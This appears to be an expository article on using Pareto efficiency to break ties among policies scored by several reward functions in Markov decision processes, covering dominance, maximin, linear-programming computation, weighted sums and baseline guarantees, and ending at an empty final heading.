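# Pareto efficiency as a tie-breaking rule among several reward functions in sequential decisions

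## What does it mean for policies to tie when there are several reward functions?

In a sequential decision problem, each action affects both what an agent gains now and which choices it will face later. A single reward function assigns a number to every step, and the best plan is the one with the highest expected total. With several reward functions, one plan may score higher than another on one function and lower on a second, so there may be no single ranking. Pareto efficiency, a concept from economics, recovers part of the ranking by ruling out any plan for which some other plan scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one.

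The usual model for sequential decision problems is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, the probabilities of starting in each state, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chances of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. In a medical application, the states could be a patient's health conditions and the actions the available treatments. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A policy is a rule that determines how the agent acts in every situation it can reach, either by specifying one action (a deterministic policy) or by choosing among actions at random (a randomised policy).

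Suppose now that there are k reward functions r₁, …, rₖ, while the states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. The value of a policy π on the i-th reward function is its expected total reward:

Vᵢ(π) = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the agent visits, a₀, a₁ and so on are its actions, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. Other work, such as *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025), sums undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, then compares policies in the same way. The k numbers form the policy's value vector (V₁, …, Vₖ), and the list of k reward functions is the reward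 function set.

*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent passes through two states and is scored by two reward functions. In the first state it has only one action, which earns 1 on the first function and 0 on the second. In the next state it can earn either (2, 20) or (3, 1), and then the process ends. Without discounting, the two deterministic policies have the value vectors (3, 20) and (4, 1). Neither policy is better on both functions, and the model does not specify how many points on the second function one point on the first is worth.

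### Where a set of reward functions comes from

The right reward function is often unknown. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards, developers may fit a reward model to human judgements or have a language model do the scoring. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that finite data and randomness in the judge make the resulting function only approximately correct, and represents this uncertainty by a probability distribution over reward functions. Grand-Clément also treats a version without probabilities, in which the agent knows only that the true rewards lie in some set, possibly a finite list of scenarios. Pareto efficiency needs only the list, so it is useful when nobody can defend a particular set of probabilities, but it wastes information when defensible probabilities are available.

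In other cases the reward functions are all known but belong to different people. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts voting methods to find a single collective policy for individuals who share one decision process but disagree about its rewards. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier proposed maximising a weighted sum of the group members' utility functions. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) derives Harsanyi's form for cases where the people served hold the same beliefs about the world.

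The reward functions may also belong to one person at different times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to help her order some. In another example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to do so, but he would want it always to do so if he became a conspiracy theorist, so no policy is optimal for both of his reward functions. Carroll and colleagues note that weighing a person's successive preferences resembles weighing the preferences of different people, with the complication that the system's actions can change which preferences the person comes to have.

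Even one person at one moment can have a set of reward functions if their preferences are incomplete. Standard utility theory assumes completeness, which means that a rational agent comparing any two options either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory without this assumption. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms because it describes people inaccurately and is hard to accept even as an ideal (quoted in Lederman, 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

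Without completeness a single utility function cannot do the job, because of any two numbers one is larger or they are equal. A set of functions can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, and the set of prizes is mathematically well behaved (a compact metric space), then there is a set U of utility functions such that

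lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Economists call this a multi-utility representation. It also applies to policies, because a policy and the transition probabilities together define a lottery over the courses that events may take. If we treat the total of each reward function as a utility function, one policy is at least as good as another exactly when its value is at least as high on every reward function. Using a finite list of reward functions is a restriction, since U may be infinite. The restriction is harmless when every function in U is a weighted average of k basic ones, because a policy that does at least as well on all k also does at least as well on every average of them. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that one of his theorems was false as stated but true when finitely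 many linear functions define the preferences.

For example, suppose a consumer with apples and oranges has two utility functions. The first is three times her apples plus her oranges, and the second is her apples plus three times her oranges. She will give up one orange for four apples, because this raises her first utility by 11 and her second by 1. She has no preference about giving up two oranges for four apples, because this raises the first by 10 but lowers the second by 2. So a reward function can stand for an exchange rate between goods rather than for a single good, and the set can contain several rates that the agent is not prepared to rule out.

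Lederman uses trades of this kind to object to the whole approach. Suppose the consumer also has no preference about whether to give up two apples for four oranges. A fair coin toss between the two trades brings, on average, one more apple and one more orange, so if she judges by expected values, she must prefer the toss to what she already has. Yet she prefers neither possible result of the toss to what she has. Lederman takes this as a reason to explore theories that give up the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery never changes the preference between them. The same objection applies to value vectors, since they also consist of averages. How much it matters probably depends on how often the agent acts. Rodriguez-Soto contrasts a commuter who cares about her average travel time over months with a patient who undergoes a treatment once, for whom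 the average may not be what matters.

### Dominance and the running example

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every reward function and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no available policy dominates it. If neither of two policies dominates the other, they are either equally good, meaning they have the same value on every reward function, or incomparable, meaning each is better than the other on some reward function.

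Many applications also have a baseline policy, a known policy used for comparison, such as doing nothing or continuing current practice. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, which takes a "no operation" action at every step. A policy that dominates the baseline is a Pareto improvement over it.

Consider an agent that answers to three reward functions and can follow any of five deterministic policies. The first, Default, is its baseline.

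| Policy | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ | Policies that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 4 | 4 | P, R, S |
| P | 6 | 5 | 4 | none |
| Q | 9 | 3 | 5 | none |
| R | 5 | 4 | 4 | P |
| S | 4 | 6 | 4 | none |

P dominates Default, with a gain of 2 on the first reward function, a gain of 1 on the second and no change on the third. P also dominates R. S dominates Default because it scores higher on the second function and the same on the others. P, Q and S are mutually incomparable. Q scores higher than both P and S on the first and third functions but lower than both on the second. P scores higher than S on the first function, lower on the second and the same on the third. P, Q and S are therefore the Pareto-efficient policies among the five.

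Full Pareto optimality rejects a policy if another is at least as good on every reward function and better on at least one. Grand-Clément distinguishes this from a weak form, which rejects a policy only if another is better on every reward function. In the example, the weak form would reject nothing. Only Q scores above 4 on the third function, so only Q could beat Default, P, R or S on every function, but Q has the lowest score on the second. The weak form would keep even R, although P is at least as good on every function and better on two.

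Q also shows how demanding dominance is. Compared with Default, it gains 5 points on the first function and 1 on the third, and loses 1 on the second. Adding up the scores would put Q first of the five, with 17 points to 15 for P and 14 for S. But the sum makes sense only if a point means the same on each function. If the second function were measured in units a tenth of the size, its scores would be ten times as large. The totals would then be 44 for Q, 60 for P and 68 for S, which reverses the order. Dominance compares policies on each function separately, so such a change of units does not affect it. For the same reason, it does not take into account how large a gain is. Q would still be incomparable with Default if it scored 900 on the first function instead of 9.

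### Equal policies and incomparable policies

People say that two options tie when they have no preference between them, but this covers two different situations. Philosophers distinguish these situations by sweetening, which means slightly improving one option and checking whether it is now preferred. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes an attitude that is insensitive to mild sweetening. Someone with this attitude has no preference between A and B, and prefers A+, a slightly better version of A, to A, but still has no preference between A+ and B.

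In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley describes a traveller choosing between a scuba diving holiday and a safari, who judges neither better but does not consider them equally good. An extra $50 improves the scuba holiday without making it better than the safari. Bales, Cohen and Handfield use a graver case in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. You can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. You then recall that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not avalanche victims, so you would receive counselling if you saved your father. That makes saving him a better option than it would be without counselling, but it would be strange to conclude that you must therefore save him.

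Bales and colleagues count two things as equal in value only if whatever is better than one is also better than the other. Suppose A+ is A with a bonus that makes it better than A. If A and B are equal, A+ must also be better than B, however small the bonus. The test therefore shows that A and B are not equal if A+ is not better than B.

The same thing happens with value vectors. Suppose a sixth policy behaves differently from P but has the same vector, (6, 5, 4). If its score on any one function rises by 0.1, it dominates P. If S instead gains 0.1 on all three functions, its vector becomes (4.1, 6.1, 4.1), which is still incomparable with P's. S started 2 points behind P on the first function, and no gain on the other two can make up for that. A coin toss is a good way to choose between equal policies, because they score the same on every reward function. Choosing between P and S always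 means a loss on some function, either 1 point on the second if the agent follows P or 2 points on the first if it follows S.

Bradley cites the philosophers Adam Elga and Martin Peterson as denying that preferences can be incomplete. Bales and colleagues argue that people can reasonably have no preference between two options even after one becomes slightly worse, including when little is at stake. For example, someone choosing between a picnic and bowling may still have no preference after the tram fare to the picnic rises by ten cents. They add that completeness would require finite minds to hold preferences over infinitely many outcomes. The dispute affects only one of the routes to a set of reward functions. A group of people can disagree about P and S even if each member has complete preferences.

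What an incomparability means does depend on where the set of reward functions comes from, though. If the agent is uncertain which reward function is right, P or S may in fact be the better policy, and further evidence could reveal which. If the functions belong to different people, the conflict may remain even when all the facts are known. If the set represents incomplete preferences, the incomparability may or may not be resolvable. Bradley's list of possible causes includes both goods whose kinds of value are hard to compare and poor introspection, which better self-knowledge might correct.

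Tests coarser than Pareto efficiency can also leave policies tied. Maximin, for example, picks the policy whose worst value over the reward functions is highest. The worst value is 3 for Q and 4 for each of the others, so maximin rejects Q and leaves Default, P, R and S tied. Pareto efficiency can break such ties in a two-stage rule. The first stage uses a test, such as maximin or a comparison with the baseline, to select the admissible policies (here meaning those that pass the test, though in statistics the word means undominated). The second stage removes any that another admissible policy dominates.

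## How does Pareto efficiency break the tie, and how is an efficient policy computed?

The two-stage rule has a close precedent in robust optimisation, a branch of operations research in which a planner looks for the option with the best worst case over a set of scenarios. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, showed that this method need not produce a Pareto-efficient choice. Several options often share the best worst case, and one of them may dominate another across the scenarios. Iancu and Trichakis call an option Pareto robustly optimal if it has the best worst case and no other option dominates it across the scenarios. They tested the idea on investment portfolios, inventories and project management. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, says the problem is not contrived and points to further examples in power markets.

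The definition applies to policies if we replace "scenario" with "reward function". In the running example, maximin leaves four policies tied at 4. Pareto efficiency rules out Default and R and keeps P and S, which are incomparable.

The tie at 4 arises only because the agent must pick one of the five deterministic policies. If it may toss a fair coin between Q and S, its value vector is (6.5, 4.5, 4.5), so its worst value rises to 4.5. No lottery over the five policies does better. A lottery that picks Q with probability q scores 4 + q on the third function and at most 6 − 3q on the second, and the smaller of these is highest at q = 1/2. Only the coin toss between Q and S reaches 4.5, so maximin selects it without a tie.

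Ties remain under randomisation when one reward function caps the worst-case value. Without Q, no policy would score above 4 on the third function, and every lottery over the other four policies would have a worst value of 4. In Grand-Clément's two-scenario example, no policy can earn more than 1 in the first scenario. Every policy that earns 1 there and from 1 to 2 in the second scenario is a maximin policy, but the policy with values (1, 2) dominates the others.

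### From an admissible policy to an efficient one

With five policies the agent can compare every pair, but a decision process with 20 states and 4 actions has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about a trillion. The usual method for larger problems like this describes a policy by its state-action frequencies. The frequency μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, where an occurrence t steps after the start counts as γᵗ. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the agent takes action a in state s at the start, again two steps later with probability 1/2, and at no other time, then μ(s, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 0.9² = 1.405.

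In these terms every value is a plain weighted sum:

Vᵢ = Σ μ(s, a) r̄ᵢ(s, a), added up over all states and actions,

where r̄ᵢ(s, a) is the average reward on the i-th function for taking action a in state s. A list of non-negative numbers μ(s, a) belongs to some policy exactly when it satisfies one balance equation for each state s′:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a) P(s, a, s′).

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts in s′ plus moves into it. The frequencies give a policy in which the agent takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. In states it never visits, the agent can be assigned any action.

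The tie-break then takes four steps:

1. Find an admissible policy π₀ and compute its values V₁(π₀), …, Vₖ(π₀). If the first test is maximin, this means maximising a number z subject to Vᵢ ≥ z for every i.
2. Choose a positive weight wᵢ for each reward function.
3. Maximise w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ subject to Vᵢ ≥ Vᵢ(π₀) for every i, the balance equations and μ ≥ 0.
4. Compare the result with the weighted sum for π₀. If the sum has not risen, keep π₀. If it has, adopt the new policy.

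The objective and constraints in step 3 are all linear in μ, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably at large sizes. It has one variable for each state-action pair, one equation for each state and one inequality for each reward function. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and three reward functions, it has 10,000 variables, 1,000 equations and three inequalities. Planning for a single reward function uses the same programme without the inequalities. Iancu and Trichakis likewise report that their efficiency step has the same complexity as the robust problem that precedes it.

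To prove that the new policy, π\*, is efficient, suppose some policy π dominated it. Then Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π\*) ≥ Vᵢ(π₀) for every i, so π would also satisfy the constraints. Since π would be better than π\* on at least one function and all the weights are positive, π would have a higher weighted sum. But π\* has the highest weighted sum that the constraints allow, so no policy dominates it.

A similar argument shows that step 4 is a correct test of π₀. If some policy dominates π₀, that policy satisfies the constraints and has a higher sum, so the maximum is greater than π₀'s sum. If no policy dominates π₀, no policy that satisfies the constraints can be better than π₀ on any function, so the maximum equals π₀'s sum.

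Both arguments work only if the programme has a solution. It always does in a finite decision process with discounting, because the values are bounded and the set of possible value vectors includes its boundary. In other settings, an efficient choice may not exist. Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, give the example of a planner who chooses any number x ≥ 0 and receives x times z, where z lies between 0 and 1. Every x has the same worst result, which occurs at z = 0, but every x is dominated by a larger one, so no x is efficient.

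The weights must be positive, not just non-negative. Suppose Q were unavailable and the agent put all the weight on the third function. Default, P, R and S would then all score 4, and the software might return Default.

The choice of π₀ also affects the outcome. Suppose the agent considers only deterministic policies and gives the three reward functions equal weight. If it starts from Default, both P and S meet the constraints, and the agent chooses P because it scores 15 points to S's 14. If it starts from S, only S meets the constraints, so the agent keeps S. The constraints exclude any policy that scores lower than π₀ on any of the reward functions, so when π₀ is already efficient, the programme can't move to an efficient policy with different values.

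If the agent may randomise, the programme that starts from Default finds a policy with a higher total than P. Q has the highest total of the five policies, but its value of 3 on the second function violates the constraint V₂ ≥ 4. A coin toss between P and Q satisfies the constraints with the values (7.5, 4, 4.5), and its total of 16 is the highest they allow.

Grand-Clément warns that randomised policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance in healthcare, because they leave part of the decision to a random number generator. The linear programme limits how much randomisation is needed. A solution at a corner of its feasible region has at most as many positive frequencies as there are balance equations for visited states plus inequalities. Each visited state needs at least one positive frequency, so at most k are left over. The policy therefore randomises in at most k states,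 regardless of the total number of states.

Iancu and Trichakis's test, as Wei presents it, has the same structure. Given a robust solution, the planner looks for a change that does no harm in any scenario and maximises the gain in one chosen scenario. If the largest gain is zero, the solution is already efficient. The chosen scenario must lie in the interior of the set of scenarios. When the set consists of a finite list of reward functions and all their weighted averages, an interior scenario is an average that gives every function a positive weight, so this is the same condition as in step 2.

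Wei also describes a linear programme that checks whether the second stage is needed. It searches over every robustly optimal solution and every harmless change to it for the largest gain. If that gain is zero, all the robustly optimal solutions are efficient. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* extends the characterisation to problems that are linear in the uncertain quantity but not in the planner's choice.

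### When the order of the stages matters

The second stage looks for dominance only among admissible policies, so a policy that failed the first-stage test could still dominate the selected one, depending on the test. This cannot happen if, whenever a policy passes the test, every policy that is at least as good on all the reward functions also passes.

A policy π that is efficient among the admissible policies is also efficient among all policies. Suppose some policy π′ dominates π. Then π′ is at least as good as π on every reward function, so π′ is also admissible. This contradicts the assumption that no admissible policy dominates π.

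Tests that set a minimum for each value have this property, because raising a value cannot take it below its minimum. Maximin has it too, because if π has the highest possible worst value and π′ is at least as good on every function, then the worst value of π′ is at least as high as that of π, so π′ is also a maximin policy.

The agent can also apply these two tests in reverse order. Discarding dominated policies first leaves P, Q and S, and maximin then rejects Q, which gives P and S as before. The result also means that two definitions of a Pareto robustly optimal solution are equivalent, because the first test is a worst-case criterion. Wei requires that no feasible solution dominates it, while Bertsimas and colleagues compare it only with other robustly optimal solutions.

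A ban on certain actions lacks the property. Suppose P, Q and S all use an action that the first test forbids. Default and R pass, and R dominates Default, so the agent chooses R although P dominates it. If the agent reversed the stages, it would discard Default and R as dominated, and the ban would then remove P, Q and S, leaving nothing to choose.

Tests of closeness to a baseline fail for a related reason. They limit improvements as well as losses. Suppose a policy passes only if each of its values is within 1 point of Default's. R passes with (5, 4, 4). P fails because its value of 6 on the first function is 2 points above Default's, and Q and S also fail. The agent again ends up with R, which is 1 point worse than P on each of the first two functions.

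Whether this is a mistake depends on the reason for the test. If the ban protects something the reward functions leave out, P's higher values don't justify choosing it, and R is the right choice. If the designers meant the ban as a rough way of avoiding low rewards, the agent loses the 2 points for no benefit. In both cases the agent should apply the test first, since the reverse order can leave it with no policy. The linear programme still works if the test is linear in the frequencies. For example, a ban on action a in state s becomes the constraint μ(s, a) = 0. The proof then shows only that no admissible policy dominates the result.

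### Weighted sums and efficient policies

Without the constraints Vᵢ ≥ Vᵢ(π₀), step 3 maximises a weighted sum. The result is still efficient if all the weights are positive, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This is the easy half of the weighted-sum theorem, and it holds for any collection of policies, deterministic or randomised. Since w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ is itself a reward function, any method for planning with one reward function will find the policy. If some weights are zero, Grand-Clément shows that the result is guaranteed only to be weakly efficient, meaning that no policy has a higher value on every reward function.

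Conversely, if the agent may randomise, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. This is because, as Grand-Clément proves, the value vectors of all randomised policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, and a deterministic policy attains each corner.

His proof of the converse uses the linear programme from the tie-break with every weight set to 1. Let π₀ be an efficient policy, so that the sum V₁ + … + Vₖ cannot rise above its value at π₀ while the constraints hold. The duality theorem of linear programming attaches a price λᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint Vᵢ ≥ Vᵢ(π₀). It guarantees that, for suitable prices, π₀ also maximises

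(1 + λ₁)V₁ + … + (1 + λₖ)Vₖ

over all policies, with no constraints. Every weight in this sum is at least 1, so all of them are positive.

In the running example, the programme that started from Default reached a total of 16 with a coin toss between P and Q, and the constraint V₂ ≥ 4 ruled out a higher probability of Q. Lowering the bound from 4 to 3.9 would let the agent move another 5 percentage points of probability from P to Q, which would raise the total by 0.1. The constraint's shadow price is therefore 0.1/0.1 = 1. The other two constraints have shadow prices of zero, which gives the weights (1, 2, 1). With these weights, P, Q and S all score 20, R scores 17 and Default scores 16.

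Every lottery over P, Q and S therefore scores 20 and is efficient. A lottery that gives Default or R any probability is inefficient, because the agent could improve on it by moving that probability to P. So the efficient value vectors form a triangle with P, Q and S at its corners.

The converse fails if the agent may use only deterministic policies. If a sixth policy, T, has the values (6, 4.2, 4.2), none of the other five dominates it, and maximin would choose it because its worst value is the highest of the six. But T never maximises a weighted sum. The coin toss between Q and S gives (6.5, 4.5, 4.5), which is better on every function, so the toss beats T whatever the weights, and therefore Q or S must beat T too. An agent that cannot randomise will never find T by varying the weights alone. It can find T by imposing minimum values, but the linear programme no longer suffices, and the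 agent needs a method that searches over deterministic policies directly.

The polytope also depends on the reward functions sharing the same transition probabilities. Grand-Clément shows that if each scenario has its own probabilities, the agent may need policies that depend on past events, because those events reveal which scenario is true. Maximising even an equally weighted sum over two scenarios is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

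*A fungibility theorem*, an online essay that credits the result to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong, draws a philosophical conclusion from the converse. It imagines someone who cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's and the survival of civilisation. If their life plan does not maximise any weighted sum of these values, some other plan does better on at least one of them and no worse on the rest. The essay concludes that the person has a reason to adopt a weighted sum and use the ratio of two weights as the rate at which to trade one value for another.

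Commenters on the essay objected that efficiency does not require the same weights in every situation. The two-stage rule, for example, can return an efficient policy for each set of options but need different weights for different sets. Suppose there are two reward functions, with a minimum of 4 on each and equal weights in the second stage. If the agent can choose between (8, 4) and (5, 5), it chooses (8, 4), because both meet the minimums and the totals are 12 and 10. If it can choose between (20, 3) and (5, 5), it chooses (5, 5), because (20, 3) falls below the minimum on the second function. No fixed weighted sum makes both choices, because the first choice requires the second function to have at most 3 times the weight of the first function, and the second choice requires it to have at least 7.5 times that weight.

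One reply in the same discussion was that fixed weights apply again if the agent assigns probabilities to the sets of options it may face and chooses one plan for all of them in advance. That is right, since such a plan is a larger policy and the theorem applies to it, but this only works if the agent can settle everything at the start. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing the weights.

### Tracing the whole efficient set

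An agent, or the people it works for, may want to see all the efficient policies before choosing one. Solving the weighted-sum problem for many different weights finds corners of the efficient set, but it can miss some corners and does not show which lotteries between them are efficient. For example, if three deterministic policies have the value vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (8, 8), all three are efficient, but a coin toss between the first two gives (5, 5), which (8, 8) dominates. The efficient set can therefore contain two policies without containing the lotteries between them, so it is not convex in general. Wei notes that this makes it harder to optimise a further goal over the efficient solutions. In general that takes a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and which can be much slower to solve than a linear programme.

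Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, proved a result that makes the search easier. The deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of the polytope, meaning corners joined by an edge, almost always choose different actions in just one state. The theorem assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state.

The proof uses the fact that any point on an edge is the value vector of a policy that averages the action probabilities of the two policies at the edge's ends. If these two policies differ in one state, shifting the probability in that state moves the value vector along a straight line. If they differ in more than one state, the value vectors of the averaged policies almost always trace a curve. Edges are straight, so the policies at their ends must differ in only one state, apart from exceptions that have zero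 volume in the space of all transition probabilities and rewards. A model with numbers measured from data is very unlikely to be an exception, but a model written by hand, with many equal rewards or symmetrical states, could be.

The algorithm first finds one efficient deterministic policy by maximising a weighted sum with positive weights. It then repeats the following steps for each efficient deterministic policy it has found:

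1. Evaluate every policy that differs from the current one in a single state, and discard those that another of these policies dominates.
2. Compute the convex hull (the smallest convex solid) that contains the current value vector and the remaining ones, and keep the faces that touch the current vector.
3. Test whether each face is efficient, which it is exactly when some set of positive weights makes all of its points tie for the highest sum. If a face fails, test its edges and other lower-dimensional parts separately.
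4. Add the corners of the efficient faces to the list of policies to explore.

The search ends when the list is empty. It cannot miss a separate part of the efficient set, because Li and colleagues also prove that each efficient corner has an efficient edge leading to another efficient corner, unless it is the only one.

With 8 states and 7 actions there are 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each has only 48 neighbours that differ in one state. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm with three reward functions, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions. It found every efficient face in all cases, while the running time of a method that compares all the deterministic policies grew exponentially with the number of actions. They also compared it with optimistic linear support, an older method that finds only the corners and solves a new planning problem for each. With four reward functions, both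 methods were fast on small models, but optimistic linear support slowed down as the models grew. These decision processes are very small, and the algorithm has to visit every efficient corner, which can mean a great many corners when there are many states or reward functions.

### When the agent learns the scenario partway through

So far, the agent has had to choose its whole policy without ever finding out which reward function is right, but sometimes it will find out before its later decisions. Bertsimas and colleagues study this case for problems in which the planner makes one decision, learns the scenario, and then makes a second. They call a first decision, together with a rule for the second, Pareto adaptive robustly optimal if the pair has the best possible worst case and no other such pair dominates it across the scenarios.

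The introductory example is radiotherapy in two sessions. Each of two parts of a tumour needs a total dose somewhere between 50 and 60, and doctors learn the exact requirements from measurements between the sessions. Each session must give both parts the same dose, between 20 and 40. Healthy tissue absorbs a fixed fraction of the total, so a lower total is better as long as it meets both requirements. In the worst case, at least one part needs 60, so every plan must then give a total of at least 60.

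If the doctors fix both doses in advance, every plan with a total of 60 has the same result in every scenario. All of these plans are Pareto robustly optimal, with first doses anywhere from 20 to 40. But if the doctors can adapt the second dose, a large first dose is a disadvantage. After a first dose of 35, the minimum second dose of 20 brings the total to at least 55, even if 50 would have been enough.

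| Doses needed by the two parts | Total with first dose 25, second adapted | Total with first dose 35, second adapted | Total with first dose 35, second fixed at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

Only first doses from 20 to 30 are efficient once the planner takes adaptation into account, so comparing fixed plans misses some cases of dominance. The same applies to an agent that will learn the correct reward function before its second decision. It should judge each first decision by the k values it could reach afterwards, one for each reward function, assuming the best second decision for that function.

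Bertsimas and colleagues prove that an efficient first decision exists if the problem is linear and the set of feasible first decisions is closed and bounded. Finding one is much harder than in the one-stage case, because even the worst-case problem is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm starts from a first decision with the best worst case and searches for an alternative that does better in some scenario. It adopts the alternative if its worst case is just as good, and repeats the search until it finds no improvement. The algorithm uses a heuristic for some steps, so in practice the final decision may be only approximately efficient.

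They tested the method on choosing where to open facilities. A company chooses among 40 sites before it knows the demand of its 20 customers, then plans deliveries once the demand is known. Each customer's demand lies between 8 and 12 units, with an expected value of 10, and total demand is at most 200. They generated 250 such problems with random building and transport costs. On average, finding a solution with the best worst case took 251 seconds, and searching for an efficient one took another 78 seconds.

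The efficient solution opened a different set of facilities in 31% of the problems. In half of these, at least 4 of the 40 sites differed. The table shows how much lower the efficient solution's total cost was in this group, relative to the original worst-case solution. A negative number means it was higher.

| Demand scenario | Smallest saving | Median saving | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
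| The one with the largest difference between the two solutions | 0.21% | 1.52% | 4.51% |
| Expected demand | −1.14% | 0.54% | 2.15% |
| Average of 10 random scenarios | −0.78% | 0.57% | 2.03% |

The typical saving was small, and in most of the 250 problems the search did not change the first decision. The savings were larger against a Pareto robustly optimal solution whose deliveries had to be a linear function of the demands. The median saving was then 11.5% in the scenario with the largest difference and 2.92% over the random scenarios. But much of that gain came from better deliveries. When the company could choose the best deliveries for the same facilities, the medians fell to 1.84% and 0.82%.

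The negative numbers matter more for the tie-break. A new solution is sure to bring only benefits if it dominates the one it replaces, but Bertsimas and colleagues write this of efficient solutions in general. An efficient solution may not dominate the one it replaces. For example, S is efficient but does not dominate R. Their algorithm requires a new solution to match the current one only in scenarios that the algorithm has added during the search. In the scenarios it started with, the new solution only has to cost no more than the best worst case, and the algorithm leaves the remaining scenarios out of the comparison. The linear programme for policies avoids this problem because it includes the constraint Vᵢ ≥ Vᵢ(π₀) for every reward function on the list.

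## What does the rule guarantee relative to a baseline policy?

Pareto efficiency alone does not guarantee that a policy does at least as well as the baseline on every reward function. In the running example, Q is efficient but scores 3 on the second reward function, while Default scores 4. Efficiency puts no limit on this loss. Q would still be efficient if it scored −1,000 on the second function, because no other policy reaches 9 on the first. If the second function represents a person's interests, that person would be better off under Default.

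The guarantee comes from a first-stage constraint,

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(b) for every i,

where b is the baseline policy. Default, P, R and S satisfy it, and Q does not. If the linear programme from the previous section starts from the baseline, it finds a policy that meets the constraint and is efficient among all policies.

The second stage ensures that the agent does not miss a gain on one function that it could get without lowering any other. The constraint alone allows the agent to follow R, which earns one point less than P on each of the first two functions, with no gain elsewhere. It even allows the agent to follow Default and improve nothing.

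### Unknown weights and an imperfect list

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the functions on the list, with weights w₁, …, wₖ that nobody knows. The difference in true value between a policy π and the baseline is

w₁(V₁(π) − V₁(b)) + … + wₖ(Vₖ(π) − Vₖ(b)).

If π satisfies the constraint, no bracket is negative, so the sum is at least zero for any non-negative weights. This means π is at least as good as the baseline for all such weights. For example, P beats Default by 2w₁ + w₂.

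Conversely, a policy that is at least as good as the baseline for all non-negative weights must be at least as good on each function, because the weights could be 1 on that function and 0 on the rest. The constraint is therefore no stricter than necessary for an agent that knows only that the weights are non-negative. The guarantee can fail if a weight is negative. For example, if the true reward were r₂ − r₁, P would be 1 point worse than Default.

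The true reward may also differ from every weighted sum of the listed functions. Suppose the closest one is off by at most ε at each step. Over the whole course of events, the error in any policy's value is then at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). In the worst case, the weighted sum overrates the new policy by this amount and underrates the baseline by the same amount, so the agent can lose at most

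2ε/(1−γ)

relative to the baseline. With ε = 0.05, that is 1 point at γ = 0.9 and 10 points at γ = 0.99. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, include the same term in their error bound for an agent that learns from an expert.

The loss is smaller when the new policy resembles the baseline, because errors in what both policies do cancel out. It is at most ε times the sum of |μ_π(s, a) − μ_b(s, a)| over all states and actions, where μ is the state-action frequency. This sum reaches its maximum of 2/(1−γ) only when the two policies never take the same action in the same state. If the weights add up to 1 and the new policy gains at least g on every function, the true gain is at least g − 2ε/(1−γ). But if the designers have left something important off the list, ε may be too large for the bound to be useful.

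### Changes of scale

Replacing the reward function rᵢ with a·rᵢ + c, where a is positive, does not change the results of dominance comparisons or the baseline test. Every policy's value on that function changes from Vᵢ to a·Vᵢ + c/(1−γ). The constant cancels in a comparison of two policies, and multiplying their difference by a does not change its sign. This assumes that the process lasts equally long under every policy, since otherwise a positive c would favour policies that delay the end.

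Maximin lacks this property. The change of units in section one multiplies all scores on the second function by ten. The worst value is then 5 for Q and still 4 for the other four policies, so maximin selects Q, which it rejected before. Adding 2 points to every policy's score on the second function has the same effect, because Q's values become (9, 5, 5). The baseline test rejects Q in both cases, since Q scores 30 against Default's 40 after the first change and 5 against 6 after the second. This consistency is an advantage when the functions belong to different people and nobody knows how to compare one person's points with another's.

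### Limits of the guarantee

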